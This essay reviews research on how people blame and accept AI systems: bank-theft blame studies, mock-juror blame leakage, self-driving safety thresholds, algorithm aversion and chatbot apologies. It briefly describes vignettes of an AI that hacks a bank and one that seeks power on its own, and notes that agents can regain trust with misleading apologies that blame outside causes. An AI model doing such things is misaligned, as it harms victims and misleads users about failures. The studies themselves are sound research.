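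The AI had committed the crime and the user had only asked for money, so this result does not show that people judge machines more harshly. In the next study, some participants read that the user had ordered the hacking, and they gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. Others read about an AI that decided by itself to seek power and stole the money for that purpose. They gave it 73 points, about the same as the 74 for an AI that someone had told to make money.

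To compare like with like, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. The average blame for each role was as follows:

| Role in the theft | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Obeys an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked for money and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

In every role, people blamed the human at least 20 points more. The figures in the two columns come partly from separate studies, whose participants differed in average age by about seven years, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The most likely reason is that a human who robs a bank on request has freely chosen to commit a crime, while an AI that does so may seem to be following its instructions too literally. Hidalgo's rule also predicts this result, because the theft is deliberate.

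Carro and Lagnado then included the AI's developer in two stories. In one, the developer learned from safety tests that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. People saw the developer as a major cause of the theft in both stories, and blamed it about as much for skipping the tests as for ignoring the results. A developer therefore can't count on avoiding blame by not knowing the risks, although the comparison is imperfect because the user also behaved worse in the first story.

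Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but barely changed the ratings for the AI. The user's ratings fell even though the user in the new story left the AI unsupervised. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, had a similar effect. Blame for the user who wanted money fell from 50 points to 28. People rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one less without blaming another more.

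In less dramatic situations, people still scrutinize the user. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) considered scenarios in which an AI misbehaved, and in every one some of them faulted the human. Some asked why the person hadn't walked away or switched to another system. Participants who were experienced users often blamed poor prompting, while others blamed the programmer or developer.

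*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on ordinary office work. In one, 602 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An investigation found that the team had made an error but did not establish which member was to blame. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two. When the team had falsified customers' finances, they gave the employee 66% of the responsibility if the partner was an AI and 51% if it was a human. When the team had only put wrong numbers on files, the shares were 65% and 54%.

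People also held themselves more responsible when they worked with an AI. In another experiment, 302 people imagined that they were on a team that had discriminated against loan applicants. They took 48% of the responsibility when working with an AI and 41% when working with a colleague. They still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, but that was less than they put on a colleague.

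The employee's apparent autonomy statistically explained a little under half of the effect in the study of 602 people. Mind perception didn't explain it in a later study. Nyilasy and colleagues measured autonomy but didn't vary it, so the cause may be something else that tends to accompany autonomy. They didn't register their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

People don't always punish someone more when they hold them more responsible. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, people could spend money to punish real participants who had behaved selfishly. They held participants who followed selfish advice from an AI more responsible than those who followed the same kind of advice from a human, but punished both groups equally. Compared with selfishness after no advice, they punished selfishness less when the adviser had recommended it and more when the adviser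 had recommended generosity.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed machines no more or less than humans. Its three studies, with 628 people, described humans and machines acting independently of each other in driving, medicine and war, and people blamed whichever one had broken a norm. In the studies of joint failure, one driver supervised the other, which may explain why the results seem to differ. Without supervision, the human has no special duty to catch the machine's mistakes, and people have less reason to treat the machine as a tool.

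### The retribution gap

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", which arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but can find nobody who deserves it. If a robot kills a bystander, punishing it seems pointless because it can't suffer or repent, and punishing its makers seems unfair if they took every reasonable precaution. Unlike the responsibility gap, the retribution gap also depends on people continuing to want retribution. Danaher worries that they will then look for scapegoats or lose faith in a legal system that punishes nobody.

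Researchers have since tested the psychological part of Danaher's argument in three countries with stories about autonomous weapons. Participants strongly desired retribution, as Danaher assumed. They also partly excused humans who had worked with an autonomous system. But they were quite willing to hold the system itself morally responsible, so many people find a culprit in cases where Danaher thinks there is none.

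A court can't make a chatbot pay damages, so a juror who blames one has to assign that blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues studied this with mock jurors, who first divided the fault for an accident among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The jurors then learned that the AI was not a legal person and had to divide the fault again without it.

Three jurors divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then divided it again without the AI. One juror moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another increased the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

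Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. How often it happened depends on where the AI's share of the blame should have gone. If the company should have absorbed all of it, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 cases in which a juror had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should have grown in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95. The lower figure is the fairer test, since proportional growth may show only that jurors had not changed their view of the remaining parties. Some of these jurors may also have changed their minds for no particular reason, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group answered twice without being told anything new.

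Blame that shifts to a victim can cost the victim money. Under comparative negligence, a victim who is 25% at fault loses a quarter of the compensation. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect all the compensation they are owed from any company or user who deployed or used generative AI carelessly. This would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. It would do less for a victim whom the jury has blamed, because the court deducts the victim's share first.

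The wider evidence suggests that people will probably find someone to blame despite the retribution gap. The danger is that they will blame whoever was closest to the failure.

### Is a different standard a bias?

It can be reasonable to blame a machine more than a human for the same act. When a tired driver misses a stop sign, the problem is limited to that driver, but a software flaw that makes a car miss one is probably in every car of that model. The same crash therefore indicates a wider risk when a machine causes it. Developers also have months to test their product, while a driver may have half a second to react. And if machines have no intentions, people can't excuse them for meaning well and can judge only the outcome.

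These are decent reasons for examining a developer more strictly than a driver, but they are less convincing as a defence of how people actually judge. If people were thinking about the whole fleet, learning more about one crash shouldn't have closed the gap between car and human, as it did for Stojilović and colleagues. The argument from testing also applies when car and driver both fail, since a carmaker has plenty of time to find out that drivers stop paying attention, yet people go easier on the machine in those cases. One could defend being harsher on machines that act alone or easier on machines with a human partner, but it is hard to defend both on the same grounds.

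Existing experiments can't settle the matter, because the machine in them usually differs from the human in several ways at once. It belongs to a company, it has many copies, and it can't mean any harm. A better experiment would compare four crashes involving the same taxi company:

- a human driver misses a stop sign through a momentary lapse;
- a human driver misses it by following a faulty rule that the company teaches all its drivers;
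- a self-driving car misses it because of damage to that one car's sensor;
- a self-driving car misses it because of a flaw in the software of the whole fleet.

Participants would learn all the relevant facts, including how much time the company had to find the problem. If they blamed the faulty rule and the faulty software equally, and the lapse and the damaged sensor equally, their standard would depend on whether the error will recur, which is a reasonable thing to care about. If they blamed the machine more in both pairs, bias would be the better explanation.

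The experiment would need about 1,200 people per story, or nearly 5,000 in all, because the gap that Stojilović and colleagues found before people knew the details was only about four points, and individual answers varied widely. That many people would give it an 80% chance of detecting whether such a gap closes when the error is a recurring one. Afterwards, the researchers could show each participant the matching human and machine stories side by side and ask whether the difference in blame still seemed right. Participants who then dropped their double standard would be treating it as a bias themselves.

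## Do people accept AI systems that are well designed?

People can blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a crash and still be willing to ride in one. If acceptance depends on quality, a developer that builds a safe and useful system can expect people to accept it eventually. How far this holds depends on how good people want a system to be, and on whether some would object no matter how good it was.

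### How safe a self-driving car has to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the level at which the RAND reports favoured release.

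People were also stricter with self-driving cars than with human drivers, at least at high levels of safety. When both were 75% or 90% safer than average, fewer people would accept the car. A second survey, of 896 people, measured safety by the share of drivers that the car or person was safer than, and showed the same gap from the middle of the scale upwards. In a later experiment with 1,925 online workers, the average participant wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

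*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) describes a survey in which the public wanted self-driving cars to cut road deaths by at least three-quarters, which would make them four times as safe as human drivers.

Some of this strictness may come from the way companies sell the cars. Shariff and colleagues cite research by Koehler and Gershoff on betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people harms them. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of itself causing harm, although the second was about half as risky overall. A company that promises to end nearly all road deaths may therefore provoke more anger when its car kills someone than a company that promised only an easier commute.

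### How a wrong human baseline inflates the demand

The typical American driver, as noted earlier, thinks that about two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. That figure comes from the first of these surveys, where the median answer was 66%. It makes an ordinary demand much larger than it sounds. If drivers compare the car with themselves, it has to beat the average driver by:

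**required reduction = 1 − (1 − own advantage) × (1 − improvement wanted)**

"Own advantage" is how far drivers believe their crash rate is below average, and "improvement wanted" is how much safer they want the car to be than they are.

| What the driver wants from the car | Required reduction if the driver claims to be average | Required reduction if the driver claims a 66% advantage |
|---|---|---|
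| The same risk as their own driving | 0% | 66% |
| 10% less risk | 10% | 69% |
| Half the risk | 50% | 83% |
| A quarter of the risk | 75% | 91.5% |

Drivers who overrate themselves will therefore reject many safer cars, even if they have no prejudice against machines. In Inverse's *Who's afraid of driverless cars?*, Bonnefon gives an extreme case in which only 2% of drivers think they are below average, so only 2% will want a car that is slightly better than average.

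If people demanded very safe self-driving cars only because they overrate their own driving, those who rated themselves lower should demand less. Shariff and colleagues tested this by telling half of the 1,925 online workers that most people overrate themselves, using driving as one example. These workers placed themselves at about the 61st percentile of drivers, while the rest placed themselves at about the 73rd. They also demanded less safety from a human driver than the rest did, but about as much from a self-driving car.

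There was already a hint of this in the second survey. People who thought they were better than the median driver had 42% lower odds of accepting a self-driving car at that level, but 86% lower odds of accepting a human driver at that level. People's opinions of their own driving seem to matter more when they judge other people than when they judge machines. A general warning about overconfidence is also a weak correction. Drivers might respond differently if they saw their own braking and speeding record next to the local average.

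### Tolerated errors in credit scores and criminal justice

People also set strict limits on errors by algorithms that make predictions about them. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany. The survey covered predictions of whether a borrower will default, an offender will reoffend, an applicant suits a job, or an insured person lives healthily. For credit, interviewers asked people to imagine 100 insolvent people and say how many the credit agency SCHUFA would wrongly rate as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. They then asked about solvent people wrongly rated as insolvent. Across the four areas, people expected errors in about 20% to 30% of cases and would accept 5% to 7%.

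The real systems fall far short. SCHUFA reports a score of 0.81 on a standard measure, the chance that the algorithm rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. A coin toss would score 0.5. COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, scores 0.68. These scores correspond to error rates of about 19% and 32%, on the researchers' simplifying assumption that both kinds of error are equally common.

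People probably had not thought through the limits they named, though. About 21 in 1,000 German consumers default within a year. The average answers would allow the algorithm to miss one of those 21 and to flag 58 of the 979 who repay. These limits sound strict, but they would let lenders turn away nearly three reliable customers for every defaulter they caught.

Unlike the American drivers, the Germans did not consistently hold algorithms to a higher standard than human experts. They expected about as many errors from algorithms as from experts and accepted about as few, with small differences between areas. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more per 100 from algorithms. These results look more like a reluctance to call any error acceptable than a bias against machines. In the case of credit,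 this reluctance also has little effect on whether algorithms are used, because landlords and lenders make that choice rather than the people being scored.

### Five qualities that predict acceptability

People care about more than error rates. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared 100 uses of AI in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* to find out what else matters. They recruited 600 Americans matched to the population by age, sex and politics, and analysed answers from the 589 who passed checks for inattention, rushing and bots. Half of the uses were personal, such as asking AI for medical advice, and half were organisational, such as letting it decide who gets hired. Twenty concerned how people treat the AI itself, such as being rude to a voice assistant.

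Each participant saw 12 uses and, for each one, ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

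The researchers built a formula to predict the average acceptability of each use from the share of people who ticked each quality. To check that the formula didn't merely fit the data it came from, they fitted it to 99 of the 100 uses, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every use. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in acceptability. Using only risk and benefit, they explained 69.6%, so people were doing more than weighing risks against benefits.

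The weights differed between kinds of use. Each number below is the change in predicted acceptability if the share of people who see the quality goes from nobody to everybody:

| Perceived quality | Personal uses | Organisational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.90 | 5.92 |
| Risk | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 |
| Dishonesty | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | −2.62 |
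| Reduced accountability | −0.11 | −0.99 |

(The estimates for benefit in organisational uses and for accountability in personal uses were too uncertain to tell apart from zero.)

Letting AI drive a car with no human on board counted as a personal use. Of the people who rated it, 94% ticked "risky", 35% "beneficial", 3% "dishonest", 28% "unnatural" and 38% "less accountable". The formula gives 3.90 − 0.98 + 0.95 − 0.03 − 0.45 − 0.04 = 3.35, close to the actual average of 3.43 and a little below the neutral point of 4.

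The 91.4% figure describes averages over roughly 70 people per use, and individuals are much harder to predict. The same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, so someone who simply disliked a use may have ticked "risky" and "dishonest" to match. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by averaging the ticks of people who found a use acceptable with those of people who did not, giving both groups equal weight. The qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation. This check probably removes some real information along with the bias, so the true figure would lie between the two.

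### What a developer can change

Developers have the most control over risk. They can test a system longer, limit where it operates, or have a person check the output. They can reduce dishonesty by telling people when they are dealing with AI and by refusing to build features meant to mislead. They can improve accountability by keeping records and letting people appeal to a named person, though this also requires the deployer to cooperate. How much a system benefits people depends partly on engineering and partly on which problem the developer chose.

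Unnaturalness is the hardest objection to change. Nearly everyone (97%) called a romantic relationship with an AI robot unnatural, and a more lifelike robot might seem more so. But a developer can often make up for unnaturalness by giving the system a smaller role. People rated relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis at 4.25, and relying on an AI psychologist as their main source of mental health support at 3.14. More people called the crisis support unnatural (58% against 42%), but far fewer called it risky (37% against 81%) and more saw a benefit (62% against 35%).

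The formula depends on perceived risk, which may not follow real risk. Waymo's cars had a strong safety record by 2025, yet 94% of participants still ticked "risky" for driverless cars. This is partly because the choice was yes or no, and a car can become ten times safer and still carry some risk. If the formula held for changes to a single product, driverless cars would reach the neutral point if the share calling them risky fell from 94% to about 39% or, which looks easier, if the share seeing a benefit rose from 35% to about 56%.

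Shariff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 572, and most people think their own chance is lower, so they will notice little benefit from a safer car. Because they do notice their commute, which takes the average American nearly an hour a day, the researchers suggest that companies talk less about safety and more about convenience. That might raise acceptance, but the formula comes from comparing different uses of AI, and nobody has shown that changing the perceived benefit of one use would change its rating as much as the formula predicts.

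### After people see an error

Every system eventually makes a mistake in front of its users. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people respond when that happens. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants saw how well the model did over 15 students, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came close enough.

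In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model outperformed the humans. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than they had. The researchers think that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after the same mistake. A driver shrugs off their own slow detour, but may stop trusting a satnav that suggests one.

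These participants lost real money by avoiding the model, so their choices are better evidence about behaviour than most vignette experiments provide. The result doesn't show a general dislike of algorithms, because most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose to use it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. A developer would then face most resistance after release, when people start to see a good system's few mistakes.

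Whether avoiding an algorithm is irrational depends on the task. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms were 10% more accurate than humans on average. Rebitschek and colleagues cite other reviews that found algorithms had no general advantage in prediction, except in a few tasks such as forecasting grades and job performance. Someone who has seen an algorithm fail and doesn't know how it compares with an expert has some reason to be cautious.

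In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same team (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) looked for a remedy. They told 288 people that a model's forecasts of students' maths scores were wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Two other groups could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose it. One could change each forecast by up to 10 points, and the other could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

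People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could adjust it, and they made better forecasts as a result. In a second study, the size of the adjustment they could make hardly mattered, so they seemed to want only some control.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts helps by getting more people to use the model, since the adjustments themselves often make forecasts worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working alone are wrong by 25 points and that their adjustments raise the model's error from 17.5 to 19. If 40% would use a fixed model and 70% an adjustable one, the average error is 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.6 × 25 = 22 points with the fixed model and 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 25 = 20.8 with the adjustable one.

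Giving people some control over an AI system works better for a doctor, who can overrule an AI scan reader, than for a passenger in a robotaxi. Letting passengers steer would bring back the human errors the car is meant to avoid. Letting them choose the route or ask the car to pull over would be safer, and might win nearly as much acceptance if a small amount of control is enough. But in that case, a developer could also win acceptance with a control that does almost nothing.

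### Apologies and explanations

Unlike a statistical model, a chatbot can respond to its own mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a preregistered study of 162 people, compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a routine one, an empathic one and one that explained the error. Participants generally preferred the explanation, but favoured the empathic one when the chatbot had said something biased.

People's preferences are a poor guide to whether they will keep using a product. TU Dortmund reports a 2026 online experiment in which 261 people used a conversational AI agent that then had a simulated failure. Some agents responded in a human-like way and others explained what had gone wrong. Both responses restored people's stated trust about equally well, so a developer who relied on a questionnaire alone would have concluded that they were equally good. But significantly more people went on using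 the agent that gave an explanation.

An explanation can also restore trust without being true. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, 193 people played an investment game with advice from an AI agent that let them down. The agent then apologised, blaming either itself or outside causes. The apology restored trust better when a human-like agent blamed itself and when a machine-like agent blamed outside causes. A developer interested only in continued use could therefore have its trading software blame the market for every failure. One that wants people's trust to match the system's quality has to find out what went wrong before writing the apology.

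### What people say and what they do

When Shariff and colleagues ran their surveys, hardly anyone could order a driverless taxi. Around the same time, in surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans who said they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla.

Use has grown quickly since then. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven roughly five times as many driverless miles as by the end of 2024. Mileage is a rough measure of acceptance, because it also depends on how many cars the company builds and how far they drive without passengers. Even so, Waymo would not have kept adding cars if nobody wanted to ride in them.

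This growth is compatible with the surveys. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, the average American mildly disapproved of driverless cars and had almost no experience of them, but a taxi service can succeed with a willing minority. In a city with four million adults, the 11% who would accept a car only slightly safer than a human driver would make 440,000 potential customers. However, a developer that needs a city council's permission may have to persuade many people who will never ride.

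Good performance doesn't guarantee that professionals will use an algorithm either. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms when making clinical predictions, although many studies had found algorithms to be more accurate at this task. Patients seem to care more about the AI's role. Most of those at the Dallas clinic wanted AI as a second reader of their mammograms, and hardly any were comfortable with it reading them alone. Participants in Eriksson and colleagues' study made similar distinctions, rating drug discovery at 4.89, emergency triage at 3.75 and surgery by a robot with no doctor present at 1.90.

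Familiarity may make people more accepting of AI. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it overall, with a modest correlation of 0.22. For particular personal uses, the typical correlation between experience and acceptance was 0.34. People with experience of a use saw it as more beneficial and less risky, dishonest or unnatural, and these perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance.

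But people who already like a technology are the first to try it. Suppose some of a city's residents rate robotaxis at 6, the rest rate them at 3, and only the first group rides. Riders will be three points more accepting than non-riders, even if riding has never changed anybody's mind. Organisational uses offer a partial check, because people often don't choose whether their employer or bank uses AI. The typical correlation for those uses was lower, at 0.21, which suggests that self-selection explains some of the link but perhaps not all of it.

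Researchers could deal with selection by giving vouchers for free rides to a random half of a group of residents, then comparing everyone who got a voucher with everyone who didn't, whether or not they rode. Suppose 40% of the first group ride and 10% of the second, and average acceptability is 3.9 in the first and 3.6 in the second. The vouchers led an extra 30% to ride and raised the average by 0.3 points, so riding raised acceptability by 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1 point among people who rode because of the voucher. This assumes that a voucher changes opinions only by getting people to ride, and the estimate doesn't cover people who would refuse a free ride.

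### Opposition that better performance does not remove

Some people reject a use of AI because they think it is wrong in itself. Psychologists call such an attitude moralised, meaning that the person treats the issue as a matter of right and wrong rather than of taste or of costs and benefits. Better performance probably won't win these people over.

Eriksson and colleagues asked participants to rate "replacing a human worker because an AI performs the job more efficiently". Participants rated this use slightly unacceptable on average (3.68), even though the AI was described as more efficient and 63% of them saw a benefit. Making the AI even more efficient would do little to satisfy someone who objects to the worker losing the job.

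Their formula also gives a rough idea of how much opposition would remain if a system worked perfectly. Letting AI decide criminal sentences without human review scored 1.85. If nobody thought it risky, the predicted score would rise to about 3.3. If nobody thought it reduced accountability either, the score would be just under 4, which is still not acceptable. The remaining objections are that it is unnatural, which half of participants said, and dishonest, which 39% said. For a romantic relationship with a robot, removing all perceived risk would raise the score only from 1.89 to about 2.3.

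Better performance strengthens the case against some AI systems, such as those designed to be biased. Participants gave a rating of 1.50 to a company that deliberately feeds an AI false training data to bias its results, and 95% called this dishonest.

Some answers to the surveys about safety may also reflect moral opposition. The sliders that Shariff and colleagues used ran from 0 to 100 and had no option for people who would never ride in a self-driving car. Someone who objected to these cars because of taxi drivers' jobs could express this only by demanding near-perfect safety. If many participants did so, some of the extreme demands came from people who would refuse to ride however safe the cars were. That could help to explain why people with a lower opinion of their own driving demanded no less safety from self-driving cars, since any worries they had about jobs would not depend on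 how well they thought they drove.

Moral opposition may still fade. Many people once called in vitro fertilisation unnatural, and it is now routine. People who had experience with a particular use of AI also found it less unnatural, although they may have been more willing to try it because they already felt that way.

### What would settle the question

A better study would begin in a city that robotaxis have not yet reached. Researchers would ask residents how safe the cars must be, with "I would object even if they never crashed" as a separate answer and space to explain why. When the service opened, a random half of these residents would get ride vouchers. The researchers would record the rides that both groups actually took for at least a year, long enough to include some well-publicised failures.

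The study would have to be fairly large, because most people with vouchers would not use them. If riding changes acceptability by one point but only an extra 30% of people ride because of the vouchers, the average difference between the groups is 0.3 points. If individual ratings typically vary by about two points, the study would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need only 64 in each group if everyone with a voucher rode and nobody else did.

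To find out whether quality matters, the researchers would also need cars of different quality. Companies often release new software to part of a fleet first, so a company could randomly assign passengers to the old version or to a new one that brakes more smoothly and explains sudden stops. If better quality increases acceptance, passengers in the better cars should ride more often and forgive a failure more readily. The most important passengers to study are those who said at the start that they would object to a perfect car. If many of them changed their minds after riding, their objection was less firm than it first seemed. If they rode happily but still called the service wrong, developers could not treat ridership as a sign of moral approval.

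## Are public judgements stable and unbiased enough to guide design?

A developer who wants to follow public judgement has to find out what it is, usually through a survey. Critics give several reasons to doubt that the answers are worth following, and each reason needs its own evidence.

Critics make several complaints about public judgements of AI, and each has to be checked differently. Researchers can test whether answers change with the wording by describing the same event in two ways, and whether they change from day to day by asking the same people the same question twice. To find out whether people hold false beliefs about AI, researchers have to compare those beliefs with how the systems work. Some critics say that people hold one system's failure against every other system, which is a mistake only if the systems have little in common. Others say that people judge in whatever way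 suits them, and to test that, researchers have to compare how people judge themselves with how they judge others.

A change of mind is not a fault in itself. Jurors are supposed to change their minds when they hear good evidence.

### A runaway train and its programmers

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 US adults about a mine train that has lost its brakes with four miners on board. If nobody acts, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Someone beside the track can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. Those who read the last version judged engineers' decision to program a robot to divert the train.

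| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, with a mention that the company's engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the man and the robot alike when the story didn't mention the engineers. When it did, about nine percentage points fewer people found the diversion permissible. The size of this drop is uncertain because each version had roughly 250 people. The drop for the robot could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points, and the drop for the engineers themselves fell just short of statistical significance. Answers about what should happen differed more clearly, by 10 to 13 points, from those given when the story described the robot without mentioning its engineers.

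There are good reasons to be stricter with the engineers. Chen and Xie point out that programmers, unlike someone at the scene, have time to reflect. Programming the decision also means that what would have been a tragic exception becomes a rule for every future runaway train.

These reasons don't explain why people also became stricter with the robot. Every robot has programmers, so participants could have worked out that this one did without being told. People judged the same robot differently depending on how it was described, which is what critics mean by instability.

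One can still defend the second answer. Mentioning the engineers may have reminded people of something relevant they had overlooked, and their verdict on the robot then nearly matched the verdict on the engineers. If only considered judgements count, the answer given with the engineers in mind should count for more. Collective reflective equilibrium, which screens out answers that depend on wording, would need an argument like this to choose between the two. But some participants seem to have objected to letting a machine decide at all. This theme appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the plain robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed one, as classified by an AI model.

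Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said the diversion was impermissible but should happen anyway. Some of them may have been confused, but Chen and Xie suggest that people can see killing as forbidden even when it is the best option left. A developer that asked only whether the diversion was permissible, or only whether it should happen, would not find out that some people answer the two questions differently.

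The experiment separates three standards that a developer might try to follow:

- how a human should act in a situation;
- how a machine should act in it;
- how a designer should program a machine to act in it.

Most participants favoured diverting the train on all three, so a developer following the majority would write the same program whichever it chose. The choice matters when opinion is more evenly divided. If 55% of people would let a human do something, but nine points fewer (46%) would let a company program a machine to do it, a developer who followed the majority view of the human act would write a program that most people reject. People can also apply different standards to humans and machines. Chen and Xie cite research in which people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit when sharing out something scarce.

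Patients might forgive a tired radiologist for skimming a low-risk scan but object to a company that programs its software to skim low-risk scans. If the company had asked them only about radiologists, it would have learned little about its own decision. The standard people apply to designers seems the natural one for a developer, since a developer designs the system. Chen and Xie leave open which standard to use, but warn that people who accept a machine's behaviour may find it inappropriate once they learn that somebody deliberately programmed it.

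Their story doesn't specify whether the engineers wrote an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples. Language models and most AI systems that read scans learn from examples, and people may be less strict about behaviour that no engineer chose directly.

### Asking the same people again

Each participant in the train experiment answered only once, so the results can't show whether individuals would give the same answer again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Choices with the same relevant features were repeated on ten occasions over two weeks, in different orders. People's answers changed enough that the researchers warned an AI tool built on them might not match people's values.

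The average can stay the same while individuals change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people really prefer to give the kidney to the younger patient, and that everyone gives the opposite of their real preference 10% of the time. On any day, a survey will find:

**share choosing the younger patient = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%**

If each person has a random 10% chance of answering by mistake each day, 18% of people (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) will give different answers on any two days. Such mistakes make a majority look slightly smaller but don't overturn it. Some evidence suggests that averages are steady in practice. In thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues, which Chen and Xie cite, people held humans and robots to similar standards in dilemmas like the one about the train.

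If the mistakes are random, inconsistent individual answers are therefore a small problem for a developer that wants one rule for everybody. They are a bigger problem for a personal assistant that learns its user's values from one set of answers. Asking each question three times and taking the most common answer would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, using the same invented numbers.

But people may also change their answers because they have changed their minds, in which case two old answers would outvote the new one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), also about kidneys, found that some participants considered fewer factors over time. Someone who starts with five factors and ends with two may have worked out what matters, or may have got bored. A developer should follow the new view in the first case and ignore it in the second. One way to tell the two apart would be to show people their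 conflicting answers and ask which they stand by, and why.

Choosing between patients is quite different from blaming someone for an accident. People who waver over who should get a kidney may be firm about who was at fault in a crash, so researchers would have to repeat the test with stories of AI failures.

### Taking the AI off the list of culprits

Verdicts also depend on whom people are allowed to blame. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors divided the fault for each accident three times, first with the AI as an option, then without it, and finally after learning how the law would convert their percentages into payments.

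As described earlier, some of the blame for the AI went to the victim or the user in the second round, in 73% of cases on one measure and 27% on the other. Both measures have legal precedents.

The higher figure comes from treating the company like an employer, which takes on all of an employee's fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. The lower figure comes from treating the AI like a wrongdoer who can't pay. American courts usually divide such a wrongdoer's share among the others in proportion to their own shares. One court turned the remaining shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80%. We have to decide which of these precedents fits an AI system before we can say how biased the jurors were.

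The jurors were at least responding to the facts. They gave the AI some of the fault in 37% to 40% of verdicts on the two stories where the company helped cause the harm, but in only 10% to 16% of verdicts where the company did not.

The third round tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the result they wanted. Some learned a rule with a sharp threshold. Under one such rule, a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing. Under another, called joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant who is even slightly at fault. A calculator on the screen showed who would pay what, so a sympathetic juror could help the victim by changing a number.

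Among jurors who had learned a rule with a threshold, verdicts crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 cases (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among jurors who had learned only rules without thresholds. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold under that rule, after assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, although the story mentioned no such promise.

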